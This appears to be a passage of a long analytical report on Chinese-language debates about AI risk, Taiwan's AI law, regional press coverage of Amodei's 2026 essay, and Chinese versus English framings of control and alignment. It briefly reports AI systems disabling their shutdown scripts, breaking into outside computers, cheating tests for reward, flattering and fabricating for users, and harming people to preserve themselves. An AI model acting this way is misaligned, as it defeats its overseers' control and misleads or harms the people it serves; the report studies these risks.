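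He then argues against his own answer. He reasons that AI learns from everything people have put into language, so in principle it should be able to think whatever they can think, and that if feelings are only chemical reactions and nerve signals, it should be able to feel as well. Tang allows that having a body might make human thought different, or that the mind might contain something people have never understood through reason, but leaves the question open. He had sounded surer in *人工智能与国际关系学：重新找回“人”* (2025) ("AI and International Relations: Bringing the 'Human' Back In"), written with Pang Xun (庞珣). They called AI "human-like but not human" (类人而非人) because it imitates kindness and wisdom without experiencing either.

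Tang argues that AI mirrors human intelligence and so will also reflect how people treat each other, including deception, hatred and war. He concludes that people must build humane relations among themselves before they can have good relations with AI, and that until then the relationship will be "complicated and dangerous". He prefers not to fix AI's future path in advance, and hopes people will learn to live with it as an assistant, a partner and a constructive critic.

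The mirror analogy explains some failures better than others. A model trained on human writing will learn how people lie. But a model can also learn to cheat on a test because cheating earned a higher score in training, and this could happen even if everyone behaved well. Tang's remedy also has no timetable. People have been trying to end war for thousands of years, while Liu expects AI to match him at his job within a year. The essay is stronger as a case for diplomacy, because hostile governments are more likely to build AI for use against each other.

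Tang's opening doubt isn't decisive either, because people often supervise others who know more than they do. A patient may ask for a second opinion, for example, or a board may dismiss a brilliant chief executive. They can do this because they can judge some results without producing them, and because the expert usually isn't trying to deceive them. Supervision is much harder when the expert is also skilled at deception.

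### Whose values to align AI with

Cao's essay, which appeared beside Tang's, is more practical. He wants people to keep the final say in any decision that affects life, liberty or important rights. For example, a doctor may read an AI's diagnosis but still signs the prescription. He also recommends value alignment (价值对齐) and says the slogan 以人为本、向上向善 ("putting people first and striving for good") is its Chinese expression.

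Equating the slogan with alignment makes a foreign technical term easier for officials to accept. It also blurs the problem alignment researchers study, which is how to give a model any particular aim and check that the model has it. The slogan covers only which aims are good, so a company could repeat it without testing its models. Cao guards against this by asking for alignment standards at each stage, from data cleaning to training and safety testing.

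The third contributor to the *Qunzhong* feature, Du Yanyong (杜严勇), fears that companies will talk about doing good as "ethics washing" (伦理漂洗) while they chase profits. His example is chatbots that flatter their users and even make things up to please them. Users who get used to this may lose the habit of criticising and reflecting. Flattery is a hard case for value alignment because it gives users what they want, so a developer who cared about human primacy would sometimes have to build a chatbot that people like less.

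In *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?*, Zhao (2019) raises the more basic objection that AI would be most dangerous if it could learn what people want, feel and value, because he traces all hostility to these wants and values. Tang's mirror leads to a similar worry. An engineer would answer that a model can learn about greed without becoming greedy, much as a detective understands murderers. That answer assumes the engineer can control which values the model adopts and which it only learns about, a problem alignment researchers have not yet solved.

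### Proposals for living together

Many scholars describe the goal as coexistence or symbiosis (共生), but most still want people to be in charge. Xiang (2026), in *Toward a New Form of Spiritual Civilization Of Human-Machine Symbiosis*, imagines people and machines reaching agreement, feeling, creating and evaluating together. Xiang also warns of a "reversal of sovereignty" (主权反转), in which machines come to dominate human development as people depend on them more and moral boundaries blur. Xiang proposes the usual remedies of people-centred values, better institutions and education. This partnership is friendlier than ownership but still unequal, because people must always keep sovereignty.

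The same compromise appears in more technical writing. 罗 and 李 (2026) propose an ethics of responsibility that "transcends anthropocentrism", the belief that humans are the centre of everything, but say its purpose is safe, reliable and controllable AI. Wang Yaqi's (王亚奇) *基于马克思的“机器体系”叙事逻辑建构智能时代新型人机关系* (2026) starts from Marx's theory of machines and ends by recommending that people and machines share abilities and feelings. Wang still calls AI an artefact, which makes it hard to explain how it could share feelings with people.

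Wang and Ma take equality more seriously. They distinguish a society with one kind of intelligent being from a society with several, and use evolutionary theory and game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to argue that humans and AI could live together in harmony. In game theory, two selfish players may cooperate if they expect to meet again and each can reward or punish the other. This gives some hope of cooperation with AI that needs people to run its power stations, but much less with AI that can run them itself, because people would have little to offer it and no way to punish it.

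Zeng Yi, who told *People's Daily* that superintelligent AI must be aligned with human expectations, also wants people to adapt to AI. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed "co-alignment", in which the two would keep adapting to each other. People would supervise AI from outside and keep the final decision. Developers would also try to give AI self-awareness and empathy, so that it would consider human well-being without being told to. Such an AI might behave well even when nobody could check its work, but if the attempt failed, developers would have given a powerful system a sense of self without reliable concern for others.

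### Zhao Tingyang and machines with a self

Zhao, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thinks the danger of AI will come from self-consciousness rather than ability. A system that could reflect on itself would know how to rebuild itself under new rules, especially if it invented a language as powerful as human speech. According to *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, Zhou's review of Zhao's 2022 book, Zhao accepts that present AI lacks this ability because it is still a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. A "super Turing machine" with free will could change its own programs, and society's norms, for its own benefit. Zhao calls the possible result "de-existence".

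He has proposed some conditions for safety, which Ding, in *The Bostrom of China?*, summarised from an earlier essay:

- People would need almost unlimited energy, so that they and a superintelligence had no reason to fight over it.
- Engineers would build in a kind of bomb that destroys an AI system if it tries to modify its own programming.
- The world would need a new politics, based on the old Chinese idea of *tianxia* (天下, "all under heaven"), with a global authority able to restrict dangerous behaviour and to control capital and power.

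The bomb makes less sense now that AI companies use models to improve their successors. Zhipu's founder has made full self-training a company goal, so the device would go off during ordinary research. A system clever enough to rewrite itself might also disable the bomb first. Even with plentiful energy, people and AI would still compete for land, chips and metals. A global authority could in principle stop everyone from building such a machine, but governments that can't agree on chip exports are unlikely to create that authority soon. Whoever ran it would also hold frightening power.

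Qin Zizhong (秦子忠) objects in *人工智能的心智及其限度* ("The Mind of Artificial Intelligence and Its Limits") that Zhao defines human self-consciousness without explaining how AI would acquire it or how anyone could test for it. Qin proposes a test based on how a system ranks its values and fits its goals to them. Without some test of this kind, nobody could enforce a rule against machines with a self, because nobody would know when a company had broken it.

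The events of 2026 also count against Zhao's main claim. OpenAI's agents broke into other people's computers, and models have disabled their own shutdown scripts, but no one has shown that any of these systems were conscious. Zhao could answer that people recovered from those incidents and might not recover from a conflict with a machine that had its own purposes. But a capable enough system with a badly chosen goal might do as much damage as one with a self. Zhao and Yang disagree about where AI is going, but both tie the danger closely to consciousness.

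Zhao has become no more confident about solutions. In June 2026, he recommended a book on superintelligence by Yang Qingfeng (杨庆峰), writing on a page published by Fudan University (2026) that all the proposed responses "have their shortcomings and may prove ineffective". Yang also led a Fudan report for the World AI Conference that July, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("Changing Risks and Ethical Responses in the Age of Superintelligence"). Fudan's English summary calls superintelligence a "leap of being" and challenges the assumptions of traditional risk theory, including that AI is an instrument. Evidently, scholars can question the tool argument at an event where Xi spoke.

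### What the classics can't explain

Foreign readers often hear that Chinese people fear AI less because of Confucianism, Daoism or Buddhism. The best-known version of this argument is by Bing Song, who directs the Berggruen Institute's China centre. Song's *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* argues that none of the three traditions puts humans at the top of the universe. Daoist stories are full of immortals, so a digital super-being would be one more being that people live alongside. The *I Ching* (易经, "Book of Changes") teaches that change is normal, and all three traditions teach people to improve themselves before they blame anything else.

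The same books also support the opposite conclusion. Wen Ping quotes the *I Ching* on the difference between the Way (道) and the implement (器) to argue that people must direct technology and never submit to it. Song cites Zhuangzi, a Daoist of the fourth century BCE, for the unity of humans and nature. *Dominating things without being dominated by objects* (2025) takes its title from Zhuangzi and uses him to warn that AI threatens human subjectivity. Wang and Zhang, in *The “Possibility” and “Oughtness” of AI Development*, draw on the traditional principle of guiding technique by the Way (以道驭术) to argue that people shouldn't build everything they can. Because the tradition supports harmony, mastery and restraint, it can't by itself explain why someone chooses one of them.

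Song's own account contains evidence against a simple cultural explanation. She says a human-centred outlook is still prevalent in rapidly industrialising China, and that Confucian scholars seem the most alarmed, because robots that care for the elderly threaten family duties. She also says many Chinese philosophers don't believe that machines will surpass humans. That disbelief could by itself explain their calm about superintelligence, without any influence from Daoism. Ge and colleagues found that Chinese respondents wanted more connection with AI than Americans did, but they didn't ask whether respondents had read the Daoist philosopher Zhuangzi.

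### Essays on set questions

It is hard to tell from these texts how many scholars hold each view, partly because some of the texts aren't independent. Yang writes that however ingenious the algorithms and vast the computing clusters, AI is in essence still objectified labour and an extension of human intellect. Wen Ping's essay, five weeks later, contains the same sentence with a few words added about complex models. One writer may have copied the other, or both may have used an approved text, so the two essays are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

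The *Qunzhong* contributors also seem to have received their questions in advance. Cao's title repeats a question from Xinhua's July commentary on Xi's speech. Du's title is identical to the headline of a *People's Daily* overseas edition page from 24 July, the third in a series on "questions of the age" (时代之问). An author who accepts such a commission is likely to quote Xi and end on a hopeful note, so agreement with official principles is weak evidence of what the author would have written unprompted, and departures from them are stronger evidence. Tang doubted whether people could stay in charge, although the question did not require him to, and the editors still printed his doubt.

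Academic philosophers choose their own subjects more freely, but the best-known ones may not be typical. The *Journal of Dialectics of Nature* lists Zhao's 2019 paper among its most cited, but the scholars who cite it don't necessarily agree with it. Qin, for example, discusses Zhao's work to criticise it. Zhao also contributed to a Chinese volume that grew out of two years of discussions at the Berggruen Institute, whose organisers invited philosophers already willing to think about AI. Counting articles on 价值对齐 wouldn't measure agreement either, since the total would include both Cao, who wants engineers to build alignment into every model, and Cugurullo, who thinks talk of runaway AI hides the people in control.

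## Chinese-language debate outside mainland China

Chinese-language media in Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and the United States covered Amodei's September 2026 essay at the same time as mainland newspapers, but under different laws. Comparing their coverage with the mainland's gives some idea of how mainland controls affect it. Media inside and outside the mainland published warnings that AI might wipe out humanity, as well as doubts about Amodei's motives. They differed most clearly in what writers could say about China's political system and about their own governments.

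### Why the comparison is rough

Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore differ from the mainland in many ways besides censorship. Taiwan is a democracy that Beijing claims as its territory, and it makes most of the world's most advanced chips, so its readers have their own reasons to follow disputes over chip exports. In Hong Kong, courts have jailed newspaper editors since Beijing imposed a national security law in 2020. Singapore's government licenses newspapers. *Lianhe Zaobao* (联合早报), the country's main Chinese-language daily, also has many readers in mainland China, whom it would lose if Beijing blocked its website.

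Editors also start from different material. Those in Taiwan and Hong Kong often translate reports from international news agencies, whereas mainland commercial sites are supposed to take political news from state media. A phrase may therefore be missing from a mainland article because it was missing from the source. A few articles from each place can illustrate a difference but not show how common it is.

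Malaysia has a large Chinese-language press, led by *Sin Chew Daily* (星洲日报), and Singapore's is a poor guide to it. Chinese speakers are a minority in Malaysia, and the country's many new data centres depend on American chips, so its newspapers may cover the rivalry between the United States and China differently from Singapore's.

### Taiwan's vocabulary

Most key terms in this debate are the same in Taiwan as in mainland China, apart from the use of traditional rather than simplified characters, but a few differ.

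| English | Taiwan | Mainland |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 人工智慧 | 人工智能 |
| Alignment | 對齊 | 对齐 |
| Loss of control | 失控 | 失控 |
| Algorithm | 演算法 | 算法 |
| Brake | 煞車 | 刹车 |
| Amodei | 阿莫戴 | 阿莫迪, 阿莫代伊 |

Taiwan's term for AI is 人工智慧, while the mainland's is 人工智能. 智慧 (*zhihui*) can also mean "wisdom", and 智能 (*zhineng*) is closer to "mental ability". The difference is a convention and doesn't show that Taiwanese people think machines are wise. A search for 人工智能 will find Hong Kong and Singapore newspapers but miss most Taiwanese ones.

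Taiwanese writers also have a common short word for information security, 資安 (*zi'an*), which lets them partly separate the two meanings of 安全 (*anquan*), security and safety. The fourth principle in Taiwan's AI law is 資安與安全, which the Ministry of Digital Affairs' English summary, *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*, translates as "Cyber Security and Safety". But the Chinese text under that heading also uses 安全 when discussing hostile attacks.

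### The AI Basic Act

Taiwan's legislature passed the AI law on 23 December 2025, and it took effect on 14 January 2026. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), it sets out seven principles: AI should promote well-being and sustainable development, respect people's autonomy, protect their data, be safe and secure against attack, be understandable, and treat everyone fairly, and someone should be accountable for what it does. The National Science and Technology Council is in charge of the law, and the digital ministry must work out how to classify AI by risk.

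The law *人工智慧基本法* (2026) defines AI as a system with 自主運行能力 ("the capacity to operate autonomously") whose output affects a physical or virtual environment. The next article uses the same word, 自主, for people. Under the principle of 人類自主 ("human autonomy"), the government should support people's autonomy, respect their basic rights and cultural values, and allow human oversight (允許人類監督).

The same principle includes 以人為本, the "people-centred" slogan that Xi used in Shanghai, but ties it to the rule of law and democratic values. A Taiwanese citizen could cite the principle against a government agency that used AI to decide her welfare claim without explanation. The mainland idea of human primacy mostly concerns humanity's position relative to machines, and less obviously gives individuals a right they can use against officials.

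The Taiwanese wording is weaker on runaway AI than Xi's demand that AI "always remain under human control", because a system can allow oversight and still act too fast for the overseer to stop it. The article also applies to the government's promotion of AI, so it does not by itself specify what a company must do about a model that resists shutdown.

Stanford FSI's *Taiwan’s AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia* describes the law as only 20 clauses long and meant to lay the groundwork for a "smart nation". Its principles are not very distinctive. Wang Chi-Hsuan (王紀軒), in *人工智慧倫理規範的立法* ("Legislation of Ethical Norms for Artificial Intelligence"), compared an official draft with a private foundation's and found that the ethical principles in both were already close to those of other major countries. These principles are therefore better evidence that Taiwan's lawmakers follow international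 norms than that Taiwanese people have a particular view of AI.

Campaigners are more specific about the state. Taiwan's Judicial Reform Foundation (司改會) has joined lawsuits over digital identity cards and the national health insurance database since 2020. It treats AI as part of the same problem, asking how gaps and biases in a model's training data could affect the courts, and has published a draft digital rights bill for comment. On the mainland, criticizing the state's own use of AI is among the riskiest kinds of criticism. Taiwan's campaigns therefore give the best hint in this comparison of what mainland controls remove, although Taiwan also has independent courts that make such campaigns worth running.

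### Audrey Tang's assemblies

Audrey Tang (唐鳳), a programmer who was Taiwan's first digital minister until May 2024, became known abroad for asking the public to help set rules for technology. In 2023 Tang's ministry began working with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, on "alignment assemblies", in which ordinary people discuss what they want from AI.

Tang's approach draws on an online tool called Polis. Users write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. They can't reply to each other, which removes the main opportunity to argue. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that win support across the groups.

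In March 2024 the ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 of the volunteers. They met online in small groups to discuss false information and AI-generated scams, such as advertisements with faked celebrity faces. That July, Taiwan's legislature passed an anti-fraud law that included duties for online platforms that carry advertisements. Tang presents the law as a result of the deliberation, though scams were already unpopular enough that legislators might have acted anyway.

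The assemblies use "alignment" for the question of whose wishes AI should follow. They don't answer the technical question of how to make a model follow those wishes, or how to check that it does. They are also better at finding common ground than at measuring fear. If 15% of people in every group thought AI might destroy humanity, software that ranks statements by broad agreement would put that view near the bottom.

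### Models trained on the wrong values

One Taiwanese example of misaligned AI is a language model that answered questions about the country as if it were mainland China. Researchers at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's leading research institution, released the model for traditional Chinese in October 2023. When users asked for the date of their national day, it gave the mainland's, 1 October. When they asked who led the country, it named Xi Jinping. The researchers had used mainland training data converted into traditional characters, and they withdrew the model within days.

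This model's output reflected its training data and confirmed fears that people in Taiwan might come to rely on AI that repeats Beijing's view of their country. Early in 2025, Taiwan's government banned DeepSeek from public agencies, citing the risk of leaked data. The mainland's minister of state security had a similar worry about American models, and officials on both sides feared AI controlled by others.

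PTT, a text-only bulletin board that students at National Taiwan University founded in 1995, would be a good place to find out how ordinary users rank these fears. Its users mark posts with 推 ("push") or 噓 ("boo"), so a researcher could compare reactions to mainland models with reactions to loss of control. However, Taiwanese researchers have long suspected that accounts linked to the mainland spread disinformation there, and such accounts could distort the results, as moderators and bots can on Weibo.

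### Amodei's essay in Taiwan and Hong Kong

The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) set Amodei's essay alongside other warnings that week. More than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the US government, and a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of recklessness. Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK, had already reported Coxon's departure in English. Clarke (2026), in *'AI could kill all humans!' warns Anthropic executive*, quoted him accusing the companies of "gambling with our lives". The headline wrongly called Coxon an executive; he had trained models. RTHK belongs to the Hong Kong government, so its report suggests that human extinction is as politically safe a subject in Hong Kong as on the mainland.

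The Taiwanese site NOWnews (2026) used the most frightening part of Amodei's essay for its headline on 13 September, asking whether AI would run the internet beyond anyone's control (AI將不受控掌管網路？). It added in the headline that two industry giants agreed with him but had done nothing. The report itself opened with growing worries about misuse (濫用), a different danger from loss of control.

A day later *Money Weekly* (理財周刊), a Taiwanese investment magazine, published a long analysis, *AI要踩煞車，還是繼續衝刺？* ("Should AI Hit the Brakes or Keep Sprinting?"). It divided the debate into a "safety slowdown camp" (安全降速派), which fears AI itself, and a "competitive acceleration camp" (競爭加速派), which fears the competitor. According to the magazine, both camps accept that AI is risky but disagree about which risk is greater. The article compared a slowdown to a racing car's pit stop, and US-China competition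 to the space race.

The pit stop comparison also fits the mainland objection to Amodei's plan, because if every driver stops for the same time, a driver who was behind stays behind.

*Money Weekly* was less reliable on the incidents behind the essay. It reported that Anthropic's models could now carry out real intrusion tests (實際入侵測試) on some organisations, which sounds like a planned exercise. It was probably referring to break-ins that Anthropic later described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The models had entered real outside systems because a misconfigured test gave them internet access, and Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned. Taiwanese readers could therefore miss the evidence of lost control even without censorship.

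The *Hong Kong Economic Journal* (信報) focused on China in its report, *Anthropic促AI發展減速 稱中國是最大難題* ("Anthropic Urges AI Slowdown, Calls China the Biggest Problem"), which drew on an interview Amodei gave the day after he published the essay. The headline is harsher than the report. Amodei had said the biggest problem was what would happen if hostile countries, especially China, did not take the same measures. He admitted he didn't know whether his plan would work, but thought it worth trying.

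The Hong Kong report described the plan's third step as coordination between democratic governments and 威權政府 ("authoritarian governments"). Guancha, on the mainland, had changed this to governments with "different political systems". Both outlets were summarising the same sentence in the same week, so the difference is fairly good evidence that a mainland editor was being cautious. But it is only one phrase, and Guancha is a nationalist site, so an editor there may have changed it out of conviction.

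信報's September article also left out Amodei's request for tighter chip controls, the part that most angered *Global Times*. This omission would look suspicious in a mainland newspaper, but 信報 had no obvious political reason for it, since its July article *Anthropic籲採措施延緩中國AI發展* ("Anthropic Calls for Measures to Delay China's AI Development") had reported a similar request in detail. The September article was only a few paragraphs long, so it had to leave something out.

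### Singapore and the brake

*Lianhe Zaobao* (联合早报) published several versions of the argument within about a week. On 14 September, its article *Anthropic呼吁放缓AI发展 《环球时报》称是美“科技右翼”的冷战剧本* (2026) put Amodei's call to slow AI development and the *Global Times* attack in one headline, and attributed the phrase "Cold War playbook" to *Global Times*. The same day, the newspaper's popular column Red Ant (红蚂蚁) asked whether AI without brakes might destroy the human world, and began by reminding readers over 30 of *The Terminator*. Someone who counted only one of these articles would conclude that Singapore's press saw the essay as either geopolitics or an apocalypse, depending on the article.

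The brake metaphor had changed since the summer. In June, 联合早报's *Anthropic警告前沿AI发展或失控 吁各国业者共设“刹车”* (2026) reported Anthropic's proposal for a brake that companies in every country would share, allowing them to slow down or pause together. By 21 September, the explainer *既要防失控又不愿落后 中美AI安全治理各走各路？* (2026) ("Guarding Against Loss of Control but Unwilling to Fall Behind") was using the metaphor to describe China's approach. According to the explainer, Americans feared that a car going too fast would get out of control, while China wanted to fit good brakes so that the car could go faster and more steadily.

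The image is a fair summary of Chinese policy, since people do drive faster in cars with good brakes. But it assumes the brakes work at the higher speed. Chinese regulators had reported a week earlier that some models had disabled the scripts meant to shut them down.

The explainer also oversimplifies the contrast between the two countries. It attributed the wish to slow down to some American technology leaders but then treated it as America's position. *Money Weekly* pointed out that President Trump supported basic guardrails and opposed any slowdown that might make the United States lose its lead. That is close to Beijing's own preference. The sharper division in September was between a few company leaders and both governments.

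Another *Lianhe Zaobao* report (2026), on 15 September, covered the Chinese foreign ministry's reply that a few countries or companies couldn't solve the problem alone and that the world needed "true multilateralism". The headline also gave scholars' view that cooperation on AI had to be separated from strategic competition (需剥离战略竞争). Their criticism is more practical than the charge of a Cold War plot because it suggests what Amodei could change, though he treats the chip controls as part of his safety plan.

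In a letter to The Straits Times, an English-language newspaper in Singapore, a policy adviser made a related complaint about Amodei's labels for China, including "grave danger" and "militarily existential", and thought it unrealistic to expect Beijing to negotiate after hearing them. One letter doesn't show what Singaporeans think, but it does show that objections to how Amodei writes about China aren't confined to Chinese-language media.

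### Doubts about Anthropic outside the mainland

Writers can also distrust Anthropic without instructions from Beijing. In June 2026 a Taiwanese blogger on the *United Daily News* platform discussed Amodei's January essay and remarked that the man shouting that hammers are dangerous was also selling the most expensive hammer. The blogger thought the essay said little that scholars and science-fiction writers hadn't said before, but found it alarming because the head of a leading AI company had confirmed their fears. The post had about 1,300 views and no replies, so it shows that this view existed in Taiwan but not how popular it was.

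Mainland critics who noticed the same conflict of interest tended to conclude that America wanted to hold China back. The blogger treated it as an awkward fact about the AI business, since customers want the dangerous product. Politics may therefore explain why the mainland critics reached their conclusion better than it explains why they were suspicious in the first place.

The American edition of *Sing Tao Daily* (星島日報), a Hong Kong newspaper, was sceptical for a different reason. *AI「剎車論」只是說說而已* (2026) ("The AI 'Brake Theory' Is Just Talk") argued that slowing down was almost impossible because technology companies were competing with each other and AI had become part of a military race. It also mentioned market conspiracy theories about the companies.

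Three days earlier, a *Sing Tao* editorial (2026) on the warning from Anthropic's researcher took a more official tone. Its title called for people to take on a "historical responsibility" (歷史擔當) for governing AI, and its summary ended with 人類福祉和文明進步 ("human well-being and the progress of civilisation"). Xinhua's July commentary on Xi's speech has almost the same pair of phrases in its title. The phrases are common enough that the similarity could be a coincidence, but *Sing Tao*'s American publisher registered with the US Justice Department as a foreign agent in 2021. A newspaper printed in California can share Beijing's vocabulary even if no mainland censor reads it before publication.

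## Chinese and English framings compared

Leading scientists and officials in China and the United States have warned of some of the same AI catastrophes, including AI systems escaping human control. The two countries' rules and tests differ more than these warnings do, especially on what a chatbot may say. Some of these differences look larger in translation, and others are lost.

### Two comparisons from 2024

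In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) compared Chinese and American public statements about the most extreme AI risks. They first searched for 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, and took further search terms from the results, such as 生存风险 ("existential risk"). They favoured statements by officials and the senior academics who advise them. For the United States, they looked for statements by policymakers and testimony to Congress.

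Experts in both countries feared an intelligence explosion and AI that escapes human control. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic by default. Fang Binxing, an engineer often called the father of the Great Firewall, China's internet filter, warned in 2020 that AI systems might harm people to defend their own "right to survive". Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, gave the US Senate a similar warning in 2023, describing how people could lose control of an AI whose goal implied preserving itself.

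Chinese officials also wanted to control political content. In its February 2024 document, the TC260 committee both warned about deceptive and self-copying models and told companies to suspend users who entered "illegal" or "unhealthy" prompts three times in a row or five times in a day. The American statements dealt more with the new US AI Safety Institute and its plans for international standards.

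Wasil and Durgin acknowledge that their selection was subjective, covered only public statements and could soon be out of date. They also included only statements that took extreme risks seriously, which excluded scientists who dismissed those risks. Their collection shows that influential people in both countries take these risks seriously, but not how many do.

For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues gathered 44 government policies, company white papers and technical reports in April 2024, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what institutions in each country say to people at home. They marked 430 passages about risks or ways of governing AI, and two of the researchers then graded how far the countries agreed on each subject.

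| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies and experts |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; registration; watermarks; testing models, including by simulated attack |
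| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

Companies supplied 48% of the Chinese passages. In the American set, they supplied 12% and the US executive branch supplied 85%. To some extent, the study therefore compares what President Joe Biden's officials wrote with what policy staff at Alibaba and Tencent wrote. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that the American side relied heavily on Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump has since revoked. They add that documents may not show how officials apply the rules, and that they relied on discussion and spot checks and did not measure how consistently they coded the passages.

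Both studies also predate the first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans wrote far more about models that act on their own, copy themselves or evade oversight. Chinese regulators have since covered such behaviour in the third version of the framework, so the gap in official documents has probably narrowed.

### Divisions among English speakers

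English-language writers disagree with one another about most of these questions. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used software to find recurring subjects in 371,312 newspaper articles and nearly 1.4 million tweets, mostly from before mid-2024. They also interviewed 44 AI professionals, 13 of them twice. Half lived in the United States and 14% in India. The newspapers included *The Times of India* and the Chinese state-owned *China Daily*, so the English-language sources here aren't all Western either.

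The professionals argued about whether experts should write an AI's rules or let it learn from data, whether AI is a tool or something more like a coworker, and whether development should slow down or speed up. One interviewee insisted that AI was "still a tool", as Chinese Marxists also argue for different reasons. Another thought it would be foolish to build something more powerful than people and then enslave it. An Indian interviewee compared the companies that control AI with the British merchants who bought India's cheap cotton and sold it back as cloth. A similar fear of those who own AI made Liu Shengyu's essay popular on Zhihu.

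Anthis and colleagues recruited their interviewees through AI events on LinkedIn and didn't compare countries, so their study can't show which views are more common in English than in Chinese. But it casts doubt on any contrast between "the Chinese view" and "the Western view".

### Controllability and alignment

Chinese officials usually ask for AI to be controllable, while English-speaking specialists more often want it to be aligned. In *Position* (Li, Feng and Sun, 2026), a paper from Singapore Management University and the Chinese company Ant Group, a system is controllable if people can reliably stop, override, redirect or limit it while it is running and it works normally when they don't intervene. Alignment concerns whether the system's aims are right.

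Imagine two AI systems that order drugs for a hospital:

- The first tries to keep every patient supplied, which is exactly what the hospital wants, but nobody can cancel an order once the system has placed it. When a manufacturer recalls a contaminated batch, the drugs arrive anyway. This system is aligned but not controllable.
- The second cancels any order on request, but its developers trained it to spend as little as possible. It lets the stock of an expensive antidote run out, and no one notices until a poisoned child arrives. This system is controllable but not aligned.

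Control helps only if someone spots the problem in time, and a criminal who has the password can use it just as well. Alignment can protect people when nobody is watching, but only if the developers chose good aims and the model learned them. A badly aligned system may also resist control if it is capable enough. Li and colleagues therefore regard alignment as necessary but not sufficient.

The preference for one word or the other doesn't follow national borders exactly. Zeng Yi and Cao Jianfeng, writing in Chinese, call for alignment, while Li and colleagues, writing in English, argue for controllability. The Bletchley Declaration, which China, the United States and other governments signed in 2023, combines the two ideas in the phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

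It is less clear whether China's leaders worry about alignment. Xi asks for measures to "forestall loss of control" in the official English version of his July speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech that this was his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She saw no clear evidence that he meant alignment as safety researchers understand it. His phrase 内生和衍生风险 ("inherent and secondary risks") was one possible hint, because an inherent risk could be a flaw in how developers made the model.

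### Human primacy and human oversight

Human primacy (人的主体地位) concerns who judges and decides. English speakers usually use several terms for the same worry. *Oversight* means that a person can check a system's work and step in, *autonomy* means that individuals run their own lives, and writers on existential risk worry about humanity's *survival*.

Suppose a court uses AI to recommend prison sentences and a judge signs each one. The court formally has human oversight. If the judge stops reading the files and signs every recommendation, people have lost primacy, even if the AI has always worked as intended. A defendant who can't find out or challenge the reasons for his sentence has lost some autonomy. A researcher who studies human extinction might not count the case as an AI safety problem, because nobody's survival is at stake.

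Arcesati thinks the Party may be moving towards a broad idea of human control that includes people's judgement, their standing as subjects and their power. She contrasts this with the emphasis on superintelligence and existential risk in international debates. The contrast is real, but there are exceptions on both sides. Qing Yuan wrote about human survival in *Qiushi*, and English-speaking researchers use "gradual disempowerment" for a future in which people hand over one decision after another. A professional interviewed by Anthis and colleagues wanted people to be like Captain Kirk in *Star Trek*, who gives orders to his computer, rather than the passengers in the film *WALL-E*, who were "slaves to technology".

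### What counts as harm

Americans and Chinese can name the same danger but test for different things. The Chinese think tank CAICT tested whether models would give out information about hazardous chemicals, and classified the subject under content security, in the same group of legal violations as gambling and pornography. In his executive order, Biden asked how much AI would add to what a would-be weapon maker could already do with the internet.

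A tester following the Chinese approach might ask for a nerve gas recipe and pass the model if it refused. A tester following the American approach might give novices a harmless task that needs similar skills, and compare the results of those who had the model with those who had only a search engine. A model that refuses to discuss nerve gas but answers 20 innocent-looking chemistry questions could pass the Chinese test and fail the American one, and the reverse could happen with a model that repeats a paragraph from a school textbook.

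The two countries also seem to worry about different victims of persuasion. American AI companies list persuasion as a dangerous capability, roughly because a model might manipulate the person using it. Siddiqui and colleagues found little about this in Chinese documents, but Chinese regulators have long had special rules for algorithms that could sway public opinion or mobilise crowds.

The rules for reporting or registering AI differed in a similar way. Biden's order required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, while China requires companies to register services that could mobilise the public. A huge model used only in a company's own laboratory would have triggered the American rule but not the Chinese one. A chatbot with 100 million users but a small underlying model would have triggered only the Chinese rule. The American rule was therefore better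 suited to catching a dangerous model before release, while the Chinese rule is better suited to monitoring what a popular service tells people.

### Who is to blame, and what to do

Writers in both languages blame machines, users, companies and rival states.

| Who is to blame | Example from China | Example in English |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | Fang warns that AI may harm people to protect itself | Bengio warns of AI that tries to preserve itself |
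| The user | TC260 tells companies to suspend people who keep entering forbidden prompts | A professional blames "the person who gave the order" |
| The company | Regulators make providers test and register their services | A developer says engineers can't just blame bad data |
| A rival state | Xi objects to "placing one country's security over that of others" | Biden restricts investment in technology in "countries of concern" |

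These examples come from different kinds of writing, so they show that each accusation appears in both places but not how common it is. Siddiqui and colleagues found that some Chinese documents put more obvious pressure on companies to be responsible to their users, an emphasis largely missing from the American texts on developing new forms of governance. Zeng Yi thinks that a superintelligence may see people as people see ants, and that the main obstacle to living together "lies in humans, not AI".

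The proposed remedies overlap too. An American safety researcher could support most of the safeguards in Xi's speech. The two countries disagree more about who should check a company's work. American companies promised independent tests in 2023, while an Alibaba white paper suggested a neutral third party for companies that can't do the testing themselves.

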